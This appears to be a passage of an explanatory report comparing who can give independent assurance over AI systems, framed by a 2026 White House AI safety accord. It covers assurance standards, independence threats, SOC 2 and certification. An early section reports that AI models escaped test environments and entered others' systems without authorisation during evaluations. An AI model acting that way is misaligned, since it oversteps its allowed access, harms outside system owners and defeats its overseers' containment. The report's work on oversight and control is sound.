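# Who can give independent assurance over AI systems: auditors, consultancies and technical testers compared

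## What assurance is and who offers it for AI systems

AI assurance is an independent check of what a company claims about its AI systems, carried out for people who need to rely on those claims. The checker gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Accountants have long done this for company accounts, and other professions do comparable work for factories, lifts and medical devices. Assurance for AI is still new. Accountancy firms, certification bodies, consultancies and specialist testers all sell some version of it, and governments have begun to examine models themselves. There is no settled rule about which of them should check what.

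Six large AI companies have until the end of 2026 to choose who will check them. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI). The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) to four layers of controls and audits. The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them for each commitment.

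| Commitment in the September accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
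| An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

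All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

The accord does not specify who may act as the outside checker. Its wording, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is "independent external auditor or evaluator". It does not define "independent" or require any licence, accreditation or experience, and people who sell assurance have been quick to criticise this gap. In December, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the wording became that the companies will "form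 an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This omits both "evaluator" and "independent", and it seems to describe a different job. Monitoring a model's safety means continuing to watch the model, whereas the September task was to assess whether the company's controls work, and an organisation could be good at one and bad at the other. The change may just be loose drafting, but anyone who has to sign a conclusion will need to know which job they took on.

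### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for assurance, and an example makes it easier to follow. Several developers have disclosed that models under test got out of their test environments. According to Mascellino, Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Suppose a developer responds by banning internet access for any model under test unless a security engineer from outside the test team has approved it in writing. At the end of June, the developer states that its staff have followed this rule in every test since January. A bank considering licensing the model wants someone else to check that claim.

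The accountants' *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* lists five elements of an assurance engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and an assurance report.

The three parties here are the developer, which runs the approval rule and makes the claim (accountants call it the responsible party); the assurance provider, which examines the claim; and the bank, which is the intended user. *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, an older version of the accountants' standard, allows the responsible party to be one of the intended users but not the only one. So a report that a developer commissions only for its own use is not assurance in this sense, however careful the work.

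The subject matter is whatever the provider examines, in this case the approval rule and how it worked over six months. This is much narrower than "the safety of the model", and a reader who skips the definition can easily mistake a conclusion about the rule for a conclusion about the model's safety.

Criteria are the benchmarks used in an assessment. The approval rule leaves open whether a connection to a server that only supplies software packages counts as internet access, and whether approval must come before the test starts or just on the same day. Two providers that settle these questions differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same logs, and both can be correct under their own criteria. Accountants treat criteria as suitable when they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and they expect the intended users to be able to see them.

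The accord gives little detail on this point. Its test is whether controls are "operating as intended", which makes each company's intentions the benchmark. The minimum internal standards that might specify those intentions are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. An auditor who signs a contract in December may therefore not yet know which criteria to apply, unless they supply their own.

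Evidence for the approval rule would include the list of tests, the written approvals, network logs and interviews with staff. The provider could also test the rule by trying to open a connection without approval. The provider then writes a conclusion, which can be a clean one, a qualified one (the rule held except in March, when the approval system was down), an adverse one (the rule did not hold), or a disclaimer, meaning the provider could not get enough evidence to conclude anything.

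XRB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand)* (2014), the New Zealand edition of the accountants' standard, distinguishes attestation engagements from direct ones. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the provider, usually the company, measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the provider checks that measurement. In a direct engagement, the provider does the measuring. For example, an outsider does attestation work when it verifies a developer's published figure for how often its model refuses dangerous requests. An outsider that sends the requests and counts the refusals itself is doing direct work, which requires different skills and much deeper access to the model than verifying the figure does.

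### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance has two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not certain. The provider collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively ("in our opinion, the rule operated throughout the period"). Limited assurance takes less work and gives less confidence, and the provider words the conclusion negatively. *ISAE 3000*, auditxyz's guide for practitioners, gives the standard wording as "nothing has come to our attention".

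For the approval rule, a limited assurance engagement might consist of interviewing the security team, reading the written procedure and checking the monthly totals of tests and approvals for anything odd. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the provider would go much further, comparing the approval time for each test in a sample with the time the network log shows a connection opening. The provider would also have to establish that the list of tests was complete, because unrecorded tests are the most likely to have gone ahead without approval.

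The two conclusions can look alike to a hurried reader. "We found nothing wrong" may follow a long search or a short one, so the report has to describe the work behind it. For a company's past financial results, accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an audit and a limited assurance engagement a review. AI policy does not follow this usage. The "auditor" in the accord could provide either level of assurance, or issue a report that states no level, and still satisfy the text.

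### Advice, testing, inspection and certification

Much of what companies buy as AI assurance is something else, most commonly advice, though it is often useful. An adviser works for the client on questions the client chooses, and gives recommendations. Only those two parties are involved, and the adviser owes nothing to a bank that later sees the report. Advisory reports can still include opinions, and the accountants' standards have a rule for them. In the Indian version, which TaxGuru reproduces, such opinions fall outside the assurance rules only if all of these conditions hold: the opinions are incidental to the job, the written report is only for named users, those users have agreed in writing that the work is not meant as assurance, and the accountant's report does not present it as assurance. A developer that quotes a consultant's favourable remark in a press release no longer meets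 those conditions.

Testing means determining a property of something by a set procedure. If a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for help making a nerve agent and the model complies with 12, the tester has measured a compliance rate of 1.2%. That may be the most informative number anyone has about the model, but it doesn't show whether 1.2% is acceptable, whether the requests resembled a real attacker's, or whether customers get the same version the tester had. A test result becomes part of assurance once an independent party compares it with criteria and draws a conclusion others can rely on.

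An inspector examines a particular item and decides whether it meets requirements, often relying heavily on professional judgement. For example, an inspector might visit a data centre to check whether the locks, cameras and guards match the security plan. The findings apply to the day of the visit.

A certification body audits an organisation, a product or a person against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, usually for a fixed term with check-up visits during that term. Certification is a form of assurance because an independent party reaches a conclusion from evidence and stated criteria. It differs from an accountant's report mainly in how much detail the user receives. A certificate confirms that the standard was met, generally with a line or two on its scope, while an accountant's report on controls can run to many pages and list each control, how the accountant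 tested it and which tests failed.

### Independence and the threats to it

Everything so far assumes that the provider is independent. The accountants' international ethics code distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion without giving way to influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the firm's objectivity. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer might be scrupulous about that developer's models, and so independent in mind, but would still not be independent in appearance. The code also requires independence in appearance because nobody can inspect a provider's state of mind, whereas the bank in the example can find out who pays the provider and what else the provider sells.

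The code then names five kinds of threat. The most familiar is self-interest, which arises when the provider stands to gain or lose by the result. For example, a small testing laboratory that earns 60% of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer content. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is largely about embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies, but it also addresses this threat directly. Its signatories say that a frontier AI company should not own or govern an evaluator that examines it, do other significant business with that evaluator, or make any payment or reward depend on the findings.

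A self-review threat arises when people have to judge work that they or their colleagues did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. (Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may offer it.) Even an honest firm can go wrong this way, because whoever overlooked a weakness when designing a control will probably miss it again when testing.

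An advocacy threat arises when an assurance provider promotes a client's cause. Suppose a provider tells a legislature, on a developer's behalf, that the developer's models are safe enough to need no new rules. The provider has publicly taken a side, and would be embarrassed to publish a finding against the same models a month later.

Familiarity develops through long or close contact. An evaluator who has worked from a developer's office for two years, knows the engineers well and hopes to join them may start to accept explanations that a stranger would question. Embedded evaluators are more exposed to this than most because they get their access by being close to the company.

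Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure. In Desai's hypothetical example, an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope of the work. If the developer also decides whether the evaluator gets to see the next model, it can put pressure on the evaluator without making a threat.

Under the code, a firm that spots one of these threats must assess how serious it is and address it. The firm can remove the cause, for instance by selling the shares or dropping the consulting contract, or apply a safeguard, such as bringing in a reviewer who had no part in the work. If neither is enough, it must turn down the engagement or withdraw. Providers outside the accounting profession may follow the same steps, but the code only requires accountants to do so.

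### What a control is

The accord's questions for outsiders are about controls. A control is a policy, procedure or technical safeguard meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. In the running example, the approval rule is meant to prevent a model from reaching the internet unnoticed. An alarm that goes off when a test machine opens an outside connection would detect the same failure, and a procedure for stopping the test and warning the affected system's owner would help correct it.

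One can ask two separate questions about any control. The first is whether its design would work if everybody followed it. Suppose the approval rule covers direct connections but not the server from which models under test download software. Every engineer could follow the rule exactly and a model could still get out through that server. A provider can often judge design by reading documents, tracing how the systems connect and thinking like an attacker.

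The other question is operating effectiveness, or whether the control worked as designed throughout a stated period. The provider cannot tell this from documents, because people may skip a well-designed rule in a busy week, so it has to check what they did, usually by sampling. Suppose the developer ran several thousand tests, and the provider picks 59 at random and finds a valid approval for every one. If 5% of all the tests had lacked approval, the chance of drawing a clean sample of 59 would have been 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than one test in twenty broke the rule. That would be reassuring for expense claims, but much less so for a control whose single failure could give a model uncontrolled access to other people's computers. There, the provider would want a far larger sample or a way to check every test automatically.

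The accord's phrase "operating as intended", read literally, covers only operating effectiveness, so a badly designed control would pass if staff applied it faithfully. Their contracts will determine whether the auditors hired this December also look at design.

### The providers

There are few estimates of the size of this market, and the most careful one covers only the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2024, estimated that 524 firms, 84 of them specialists, supplied AI assurance goods and services in the country, employed more than 12,000 people in total and added about £1 billion to the economy. The estimate is two years old and uses a broad definition that includes software tools as well as services. The number of firms that could give an independent conclusion about an AI system must be much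 smaller.

The organisations that might provide assurance over AI systems fall into a few types. One is accountancy firms, whose licensed accountants work under their profession's assurance standards and ethics code. The largest are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Besides auditing accounts, these firms report on other companies' controls. Many business customers already know the SOC 2 report, a US accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and related matters.

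Certification bodies, such as the British firm BSI, audit organisations against published standards and issue certificates. Many are accredited, which means an outside authority has formally recognised them as competent and impartial.

Consultancies are paid to help clients design and improve what they do. For AI, that includes writing policies, setting up risk processes and preparing a company for an audit by someone else. Some consultancies also review a client's safeguards and give a view on them.

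Technical testers examine the models directly. They evaluate what a model can do, attack its safeguards to see whether they hold, or study its internal workings. METR and Apollo Research are two examples, both young organisations whose staff come mostly from AI research.

Public examiners are government bodies that carry out examinations with their own staff and under public authority, as bank supervisors do. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is the closest equivalent in AI, although developers have mostly given it access voluntarily.

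These types describe kinds of work better than companies. The big accountancy firms all have large advisory arms, so the same firm might advise a developer on its safeguards or give an assurance report on them. Under the profession's rules, advising the developer can bar the firm from giving the report.

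## The case for accountancy firms

Accountants regard the rules restricting what they may do for a client as their main qualification for AI assurance. They argue that their reports can be trusted, not that they know more about AI than a specialist tester. A bank that reads a report on a developer's safeguards can rarely repeat the work, so it depends on whoever signed the report. An accountant who signs carelessly could lose their licence and reputation, and possibly a good deal of money.

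*Closing the AI trust gap* (2025) makes the case for accountancy firms. It is a joint report by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and CPA Canada, the professional bodies for licensed accountants (CPAs) in the two countries. Melissa Robertson, who co-wrote the report, summarised the argument in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). She said that accountancy is a regulated profession that already has the processes, standards and tools to ensure quality.

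The two bodies use "AI assurance" only for a formal conclusion based on evidence. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, they warn that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also provide work under that name, which may not follow the same professional standards. Both bodies have an interest in calling CPAs "uniquely positioned" to provide the service, because they represent people who would sell it, but their reasons still merit examination.

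### What stands behind an accountant's signature

In the US, a CPA needs a state licence to sign an assurance report. Getting the licence takes exams and supervised experience, and keeping it takes continuing training. State boards use the licence to enforce the ethics code. If a partner reports on a developer's internet-approval rule while owning shares in the developer, a board can suspend or revoke the partner's licence, and the partner then has to stop signing reports. The head of an unregulated AI testing company who did the same would risk losing only customers.

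The international quality management standard, ISQM 1, also requires firms to identify what could go wrong with their engagements, put responses in place, monitor whether those responses work and evaluate the whole system at least once a year. For riskier engagements, the firm appoints a reviewer from outside the team to go through the main judgements, and the partner cannot date the report until the reviewer has finished. A partner under pressure from an important client therefore has to convince the reviewer too.

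American firms that give assurance undergo a peer review every three years, in which outside accountants read a selection of the firm's files from completed engagements. If the firm does SOC 2 work, the reviewer must include at least one SOC 2 engagement. But the firm hires its own reviewer, and the tougher, publicly backed inspectors concentrate on financial audits, where they still find serious faults.

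Legal liability also gives accountancy firms a reason to be careful, since they may have to pay for a wrong opinion. A bank that loses money by relying on a negligent report may be able to sue the firm that signed it, although contracts often cap the damages and limit who may rely on the report. Liability has already affected what firms will offer. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported a warning from Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, that AI assurance could take time to develop, particularly because firms could owe large sums if a product they had assured did not work as expected. Such delay is frustrating for would-be customers, but it is also some evidence that liability makes firms more careful about the opinions they give.

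The last argument for accountancy firms is their professional scepticism, which the profession's standards describe as a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of evidence. An accountant checking the internet-approval rule would draw the network logs directly from the system instead of accepting a spreadsheet from the test team, and would ask who can edit those logs. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA tied this scepticism to standards that "have gone through due process". Good technical testers are sceptical too, but the accountants' rules also require a file that shows a later inspector what the partner relied on and why.

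These mechanisms all discourage the accountant from being careless or biased, but they do much less to ensure that the accountant understands the model.

### The rules for assurance work

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in 2013, is the main international standard for assurance over anything other than past financial results. It is general enough to cover greenhouse gas figures, a charity's spending or an AI developer's safeguards. People who are not accountants can also use it if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountancy profession's own. An AI testing company could therefore issue an ISAE 3000 report, but it would first have to build the quality system and accept the ethical restrictions that accountancy firms already have.

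American CPAs work under the AICPA's attestation standards instead. AT-C 105 sets out the requirements common to all engagements, including independence and the conditions for accepting the work. Americans call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination, and AT-C 205 covers the ordinary type. The company makes a written assertion, for example that its controls worked throughout the year, and the accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion. Other sections cover direct examinations and limited assurance engagements, which are called reviews.

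The AICPA is revising these standards, partly because clients increasingly ask accountants for assurance on matters other than financial statements. The public could comment on the draft until 30 June 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, a blog post from a compliance vendor, predicts that SOC 2 auditors would look harder at whether a client's evidence is complete and reliable. That would matter for AI, where much of the evidence comes from the developer's own logging systems.

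Part 4B of the international ethics code sets independence rules for assurance other than audits and reviews of financial statements, including assurance over AI systems. The firm must be independent of the company responsible for the subject matter, and must assess and address the five threats to independence described earlier. It also may not take on management's responsibilities for what it is examining. For example, a firm that decided for a developer which models could go online could not then report on how well the approval rule worked. CPAs in the US follow the AICPA's code, which has broadly similar rules.

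An accountant may use an outside expert's work, and for AI usually will. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the profession's code of ethics. Its standard *Using the Work of an External Expert* requires the accountant to evaluate whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. If the expert lacks any of these, the accountant may not use the work. ICAS's *IESBA publishes their Using the Work of an External Expert Standard* attributes the rules to the growing use of experts in areas such as technology, and to the danger that accountants will rely on them too much.

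Accountancy firms must check outside experts' objectivity more thoroughly for assurance work than for other work. For example, a firm that wants a small attack-testing company to help judge a developer's safeguards against misuse would have to ask about the company's financial interests in the developer, its business with the developer and its past work there. If most of the company's income came from the developer, the firm would probably have to find someone else. IESBA (2025) excludes a firm's own employees from these rules, so a firm that hires machine-learning researchers applies its ordinary rules for team members to them. The accountant who signs is solely responsible for the conclusion, regardless of who contributes.

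RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts* explains that the matching changes to ISAE 3000 apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. This complicates hiring an auditor this month, because two firms examining similar developers under the international standards could face different rules on using experts if they began work a week apart.

### One engagement from acceptance to signature

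*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in Compact, a journal that KPMG publishes in the Netherlands, follows an imaginary lender called SmartLoan. Its AI system calculates a risk score from an applicant's income, regular costs, payment history and debts, then uses the score to approve the application, reject it or send it to a member of staff. Rejected applicants receive an explanation that names a change that would have led to approval, such as a monthly income €500 higher. A bank that funds SmartLoan's loans might want reasonable assurance that the system and the controls around it worked properly from January to June.

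Before accepting an engagement, the accountancy firm checks that it is independent and can assemble a team that understands both credit and machine learning. If its consultants helped to set SmartLoan's score thresholds last year, it would probably have to refuse. ISAE 3000 also requires that the subject matter be suitable for examination, that the criteria be suitable and available to the bank, that the firm expect to get the evidence it needs, and that the engagement have a rational purpose. If SmartLoan won't release data on rejected applicants, the firm has to decline, because it could not reach a conclusion on fairness without that data. If these conditions are met, the two sides sign an engagement letter that fixes the scope, the level of assurance and the form of the report.

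The KPMG journal's criteria of fairness, reliability and security need more work, because nobody can test "fairness" until someone defines it. The accountant can test more specific commitments. For example, SmartLoan might commit to measuring every month whether men and women with similar finances get similar decisions, and to having a named manager investigate any gap above two percentage points. It might also commit to giving accurate explanations to at least 95% of rejected applicants.

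The team then plans its work by identifying where the system is most likely to fall short and deciding how big a failure would have to be to change the bank's mind. Accountants call this threshold materiality. An explanation that is wrong by €5 probably isn't material, but scoring every self-employed applicant with the wrong data for a month probably is. The team puts most of its effort into the risks that could lead to material failures.

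Compact divides the testing into qualitative and quantitative work. The qualitative work covers the organisation around the system: who governs it, how SmartLoan checks its data and approves new versions, and when staff step in. Here the team would read all six monthly fairness reports and follow up every gap above two points. The quantitative work tests the system's behaviour directly, for example by feeding it difficult inputs or checking that it treats similar cases consistently. Statistical tools can also estimate how much each input contributed to a decision.

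The explanations are fairly easy to test this way. The team could first confirm that a copy of the system matches the live version, then pick 200 rejected applications at random, make the change each explanation recommended and run them again through the copy. Suppose 196 now pass and four fail. The sample failure rate is 2%, and the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, so SmartLoan meets its criterion. If 12 had failed, the sample rate would have been 6% and the team would have had a problem to discuss with management.

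Suppose the qualitative work also shows that SmartLoan produced no fairness report in March because a data feed had broken. The company re-created the report in May and found no gap. The team then has to judge whether the missed report matters. The re-created report is decent evidence that nobody was treated unfairly in March, but the control did not work that month, and an unfair pattern could have gone unnoticed for weeks. If the bank was relying on monthly monitoring, the partner might well qualify the conclusion.

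Near the end, SmartLoan's managers confirm in writing that they have handed over all relevant information, and the team checks whether anything important has happened since June. The partner reviews the file, answers questions from the quality reviewer, if there is one, and signs the report. The bank receives a report that sets out the system and period covered, the criteria, the level of assurance, the work done and its limits, and the conclusion. It also includes a statement that the firm followed the profession's ethics and quality rules.

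### SOC 2 reports

Most accountants' reports on technology companies follow a standard American format called SOC, short for System and Organization Controls. SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 2 report contains management's description of the system, management's assertion about its controls and the accountant's opinion. SOC 3 reports cover the same matters as SOC 2 in a short version for the general public.

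A bank that asks only for "a SOC 2" could get either a type 1 or a type 2 report. A type 1 report covers whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed as of one date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly between three months and a year, and it lists the accountant's tests and their results. A type 1 report dated 30 June would show that the internet-approval rule was sensibly designed and in place on that day. A type 2 report for January to June would also show whether staff had followed the rule.

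The choice of period matters more for AI than for most software. According to Accounting Today, the AICPA and CPA Canada acknowledge in their joint report that evidence from a single point in time is less relevant for AI systems because these systems evolve. The two bodies suggest a period of perhaps six months or a year, which the responsible party would choose. Some frontier developers now release several models in that time, so a type 2 report may describe controls over models that its readers have stopped using.

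Existing SOC 2 criteria do not deal specifically with AI, though accountants can fit some AI risks into them. For example, the criteria require a company to assess its risks, and a company that runs on AI should include AI in that assessment. But *AI Accuracy*, marketing material from the accountancy firm Sensiba, acknowledges that traditional SOC reports don't validate a model's logic or check it for bias. Sensiba sells agreed-upon procedures for this purpose, in which the accountant carries out specified tests and reports the results. These can be useful, but they aren't assurance because the accountant doesn't give an opinion or conclusion.

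The AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft reorganises the criteria, merges overlapping ones and adds material on AI governance and model monitoring. The draft also covers prompt manipulation (giving a model text designed to make it ignore its instructions) and data poisoning (planting misleading examples in the data a model learns from). Other additions cover the management of training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with earlier use allowed.

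A further draft followed in November. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that the AICPA also wants to update its criteria for management's description of the system. This could matter as much as the new material on risks, because readers need to know which models and versions the description includes to understand what the opinion covers.

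The AI additions are less demanding than they sound, because the AICPA has proposed them as "points of focus" rather than criteria. A point of focus is a feature that usually helps to meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point, and the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. If the 2027 version keeps this approach, a developer could receive a clean SOC 2 opinion without any specific control against data poisoning, as long as its auditor accepted that other controls met the criterion. The required start date is exactly a year after the companies in the White House accord are due to have hired their auditors.

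### What the Big Four sell

In June 2025, PwC announced an "Assurance for AI" service in the US, offering independent views on the integrity, robustness and fairness of AI systems, along with assessments of governance, data sourcing and clients' own testing (PwC, 2025). The British firm's announcement in July was more precise. PwC UK (2025) said that it would for the first time give formal independent assurance over "relevant AI controls", under professional standards such as the IAASB's. It distinguished this from its existing advisory work and its testing of AI tools.

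KPMG's American firm announced its AI assurance services in September 2025. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) lists risk assessments and control testing, model validation, checks on system changes that could affect financial reporting, and formal attestation. For attestation, KPMG named SOC and other frameworks, such as FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. These frameworks deal mainly with security, so a client that wanted a formal opinion on the accuracy of its model's answers would need different criteria.

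Richard Jackson, who leads AI for EY's assurance business, told the Journal of Accountancy that the firm was updating SOC reports and developing attestation services to cover an AI system from development to retirement. Deloitte told Kissin in mid-2025 that it was preparing to launch AI assurance, and its audit partner Richard Tedder called such assurance "critical" to the adoption of AI.

At the time, EY's Morgan thought that the industry was "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model, and that no Big Four firm was ready to give complete assurance. Morgan's reason was that models keep taking in data and developing, so they do not always respond in the same way. PwC launched its American service the next day. The launch conflicts with Morgan's view less than it seems to, at least for the service that PwC described in Britain, because an opinion on the controls around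 a model is a much more limited claim than an opinion on the model itself.

It is hard to tell how many formal opinions have followed. None of these announcements names a client or reproduces a signed opinion on an AI system, and Robertson said in July 2025 that many CPA firms were "still exploring" the service. Firms may have issued opinions the public can't see, because SOC 2 reports go to a restricted group of readers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the AICPA has also moved into certification, through a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for AI systems and agents.

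### Do accountants have the skill?

Accountancy training does not prepare anyone to judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with bioweapons was a good one. The profession usually replies that the accountant doesn't have to do it alone. The standards require the team as a whole to have enough expertise, and Jackson described pairing an auditor with an IT professional to assess risks together. In their joint report, the AICPA and CPA Canada likewise expect some CPA-led teams to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

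Some accountants go further and argue that they already have the skill they need most. An essay in Accounting Today on an agenda for the profession points out that auditors examine a bank's controls rather than each of the millions of transactions it processes in a day. On this view, an audit of an AI system would examine parts of the process that produces the outputs, such as training objectives and evaluation criteria, without checking every output.

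For many claims, an accountancy firm can fill gaps in its technical knowledge by using experts. Whether staff approved each connection, whether the security team reviewed each alarm and whether the board received the reports it was promised are ordinary audit questions with some unfamiliar technical terms. Using experts works less well for a bioweapons test, because the accountant needs a fair amount of knowledge to evaluate the expert's competence and the adequacy of the expert's work. An accountant who knows too little will either accept whatever the expert concludes or hire a second expert to check the first. The accountant then adds independence, a disciplined process and a firm that can be sued. These may be worth paying for, but customers should know that the conclusion rests mostly on the experts.

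### Who sets the criteria?

Accountants can reach a conclusion only if they have suitable criteria to judge against, and the AICPA and CPA Canada themselves name the lack of such criteria as one of the main obstacles to AI assurance. They warn that without an agreed frame of reference, readers can interpret a conclusion about fairness or explainability however they like.

They answer that either the company responsible for the system or the party commissioning the work can select the criteria, and that the commissioning party must decide whether the criteria suit its purposes. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which makes audit software, calls the early discussions about this "scope negotiation". The KPMG journal advises auditors to start from recognised frameworks, adapt them to the system and be open about how they chose. Some adaptation is plainly necessary because, as Jackson put it,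 people tolerate much less error from an AI that performs heart surgery than from one that books a holiday.

Companies may choose criteria they already meet. SmartLoan could define fairness as approving the same share of men and women, or as approving the same share of the men and women who would repay. When men and women have different repayment rates, a system will generally fail at least one of these definitions. SmartLoan could compute both, commit to the one it passes and honestly earn a clean opinion. A careful accountant should object, because suitable criteria have to be neutral and complete as well as measurable. But the accountant would first have to notice the choice, and then be willing to lose the work by objecting.

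A lack of criteria is a problem for every provider, but it constrains accountants more. A technical tester can publish how often a model complied with dangerous requests and let others argue about whether that rate is acceptable, while an accountant needs the threshold beforehand to give an opinion. Some thresholds for frontier models may come from the minimum internal standards due under the White House accord, and the companies will presumably write those standards themselves.

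### Looser independence rules outside financial audit

The ethics code has its strictest rules for audits of financial statements, especially those of listed companies and other public interest entities. An AI engagement for a developer whose accounts the firm does not audit falls under Part 4B of the code, which leaves much more to the firm's judgement.

| Matter | Audit of a listed company's accounts | AI assurance under Part 4B |
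|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one client's fees | Extra safeguards once the client provides over 15% of the firm's fees for two years running; the firm must normally resign after five such years | No fixed limit; the firm assesses the threat and responds |
| Long service | The lead partner may serve seven years, then must stay away for five | No fixed term; the firm decides whether and when to rotate people |
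| Other services to the client | No service that might create a self-review threat to the audit | No management responsibility for the subject matter; otherwise the firm assesses the threat and may apply safeguards |
| Sister firms in the same network | Must be independent of the client too | The firm considers their interests if it has reason to think they create a threat |

Suppose a Big Four firm has a large contract to help a developer sell its models to other businesses, and the developer also wants the firm's opinion on its safety controls. If the firm audited the developer's accounts, the rules might well prohibit the sales contract, and the developer's audit committee would at least have to consider whether to allow it. For the safety opinion, Part 4B may allow the firm to keep both jobs if different people do them and neither job involves designing or running the controls. This worry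 is realistic because the big firms have both advisory arms and alliances with AI companies.

Accountants can reply that Part 4B still deals with the most direct conflict, in which a firm checks its own work. According to KSM, the AICPA's SOC 2 guidance also sets out the limits that apply when a CPA firm helps a client integrate software for monitoring its own SOC compliance. The profession could extend its strictest rules to AI, as it has done for sustainability assurance. Accounting Today's *IESBA offers guidance on using external experts, sustainability assurance* notes that IESBA's independence rules for that field match those for financial audits and take effect this month.

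For now, a buyer who wants audit-level independence has to put it in the contract. The buyer could take some wording from the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, because its bar on other significant business with the developer is stricter than the condition Part 4B places on accountants.

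## The case for accredited certification bodies

A body that certifies how a company manages AI may not also advise that company on managing AI, even through separate teams. A buyer has to negotiate a similar rule with an accountancy firm. Accredited certifiers also answer to an outside authority, which examines their procedures, checks their staff's competence, watches their auditors at work and can withdraw its approval.

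### The chain of trust

A certification body audits a company against a published standard. For the management of AI, the standard is ISO/IEC 42001, and anyone can buy a copy to see what a certified company had to do. An accreditation authority vouches for the certification body, so a bank that has never heard of the certifier can still rely on the certificate if it trusts the authority.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation authority, describe the European version of this system in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Each EU country has a single accreditation authority, a non-profit public body that assesses and monitors private certifiers. It uses a different standard for each kind of work: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for auditing management systems, 17065 for certifying products, 17025 for testing laboratories and 17020 for inspection. A body accredited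 to audit management systems has therefore not shown that it can test a model.

Accreditation authorities also recognise one another's decisions, so a certificate from one country can count in another. According to TRECCERT, which certifies individual professionals, a new organisation called Global Accreditation Cooperation has run a single worldwide recognition arrangement since January 2026.

Certifiers can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited, and an unaccredited certificate can look much like an accredited one. The bank should look for the accreditation authority's mark and confirm with the authority that the certifier's accreditation is real and covers ISO/IEC 42001. Some reformers want anyone who audits a frontier AI developer to be accredited.

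### Keeping advice and certification apart

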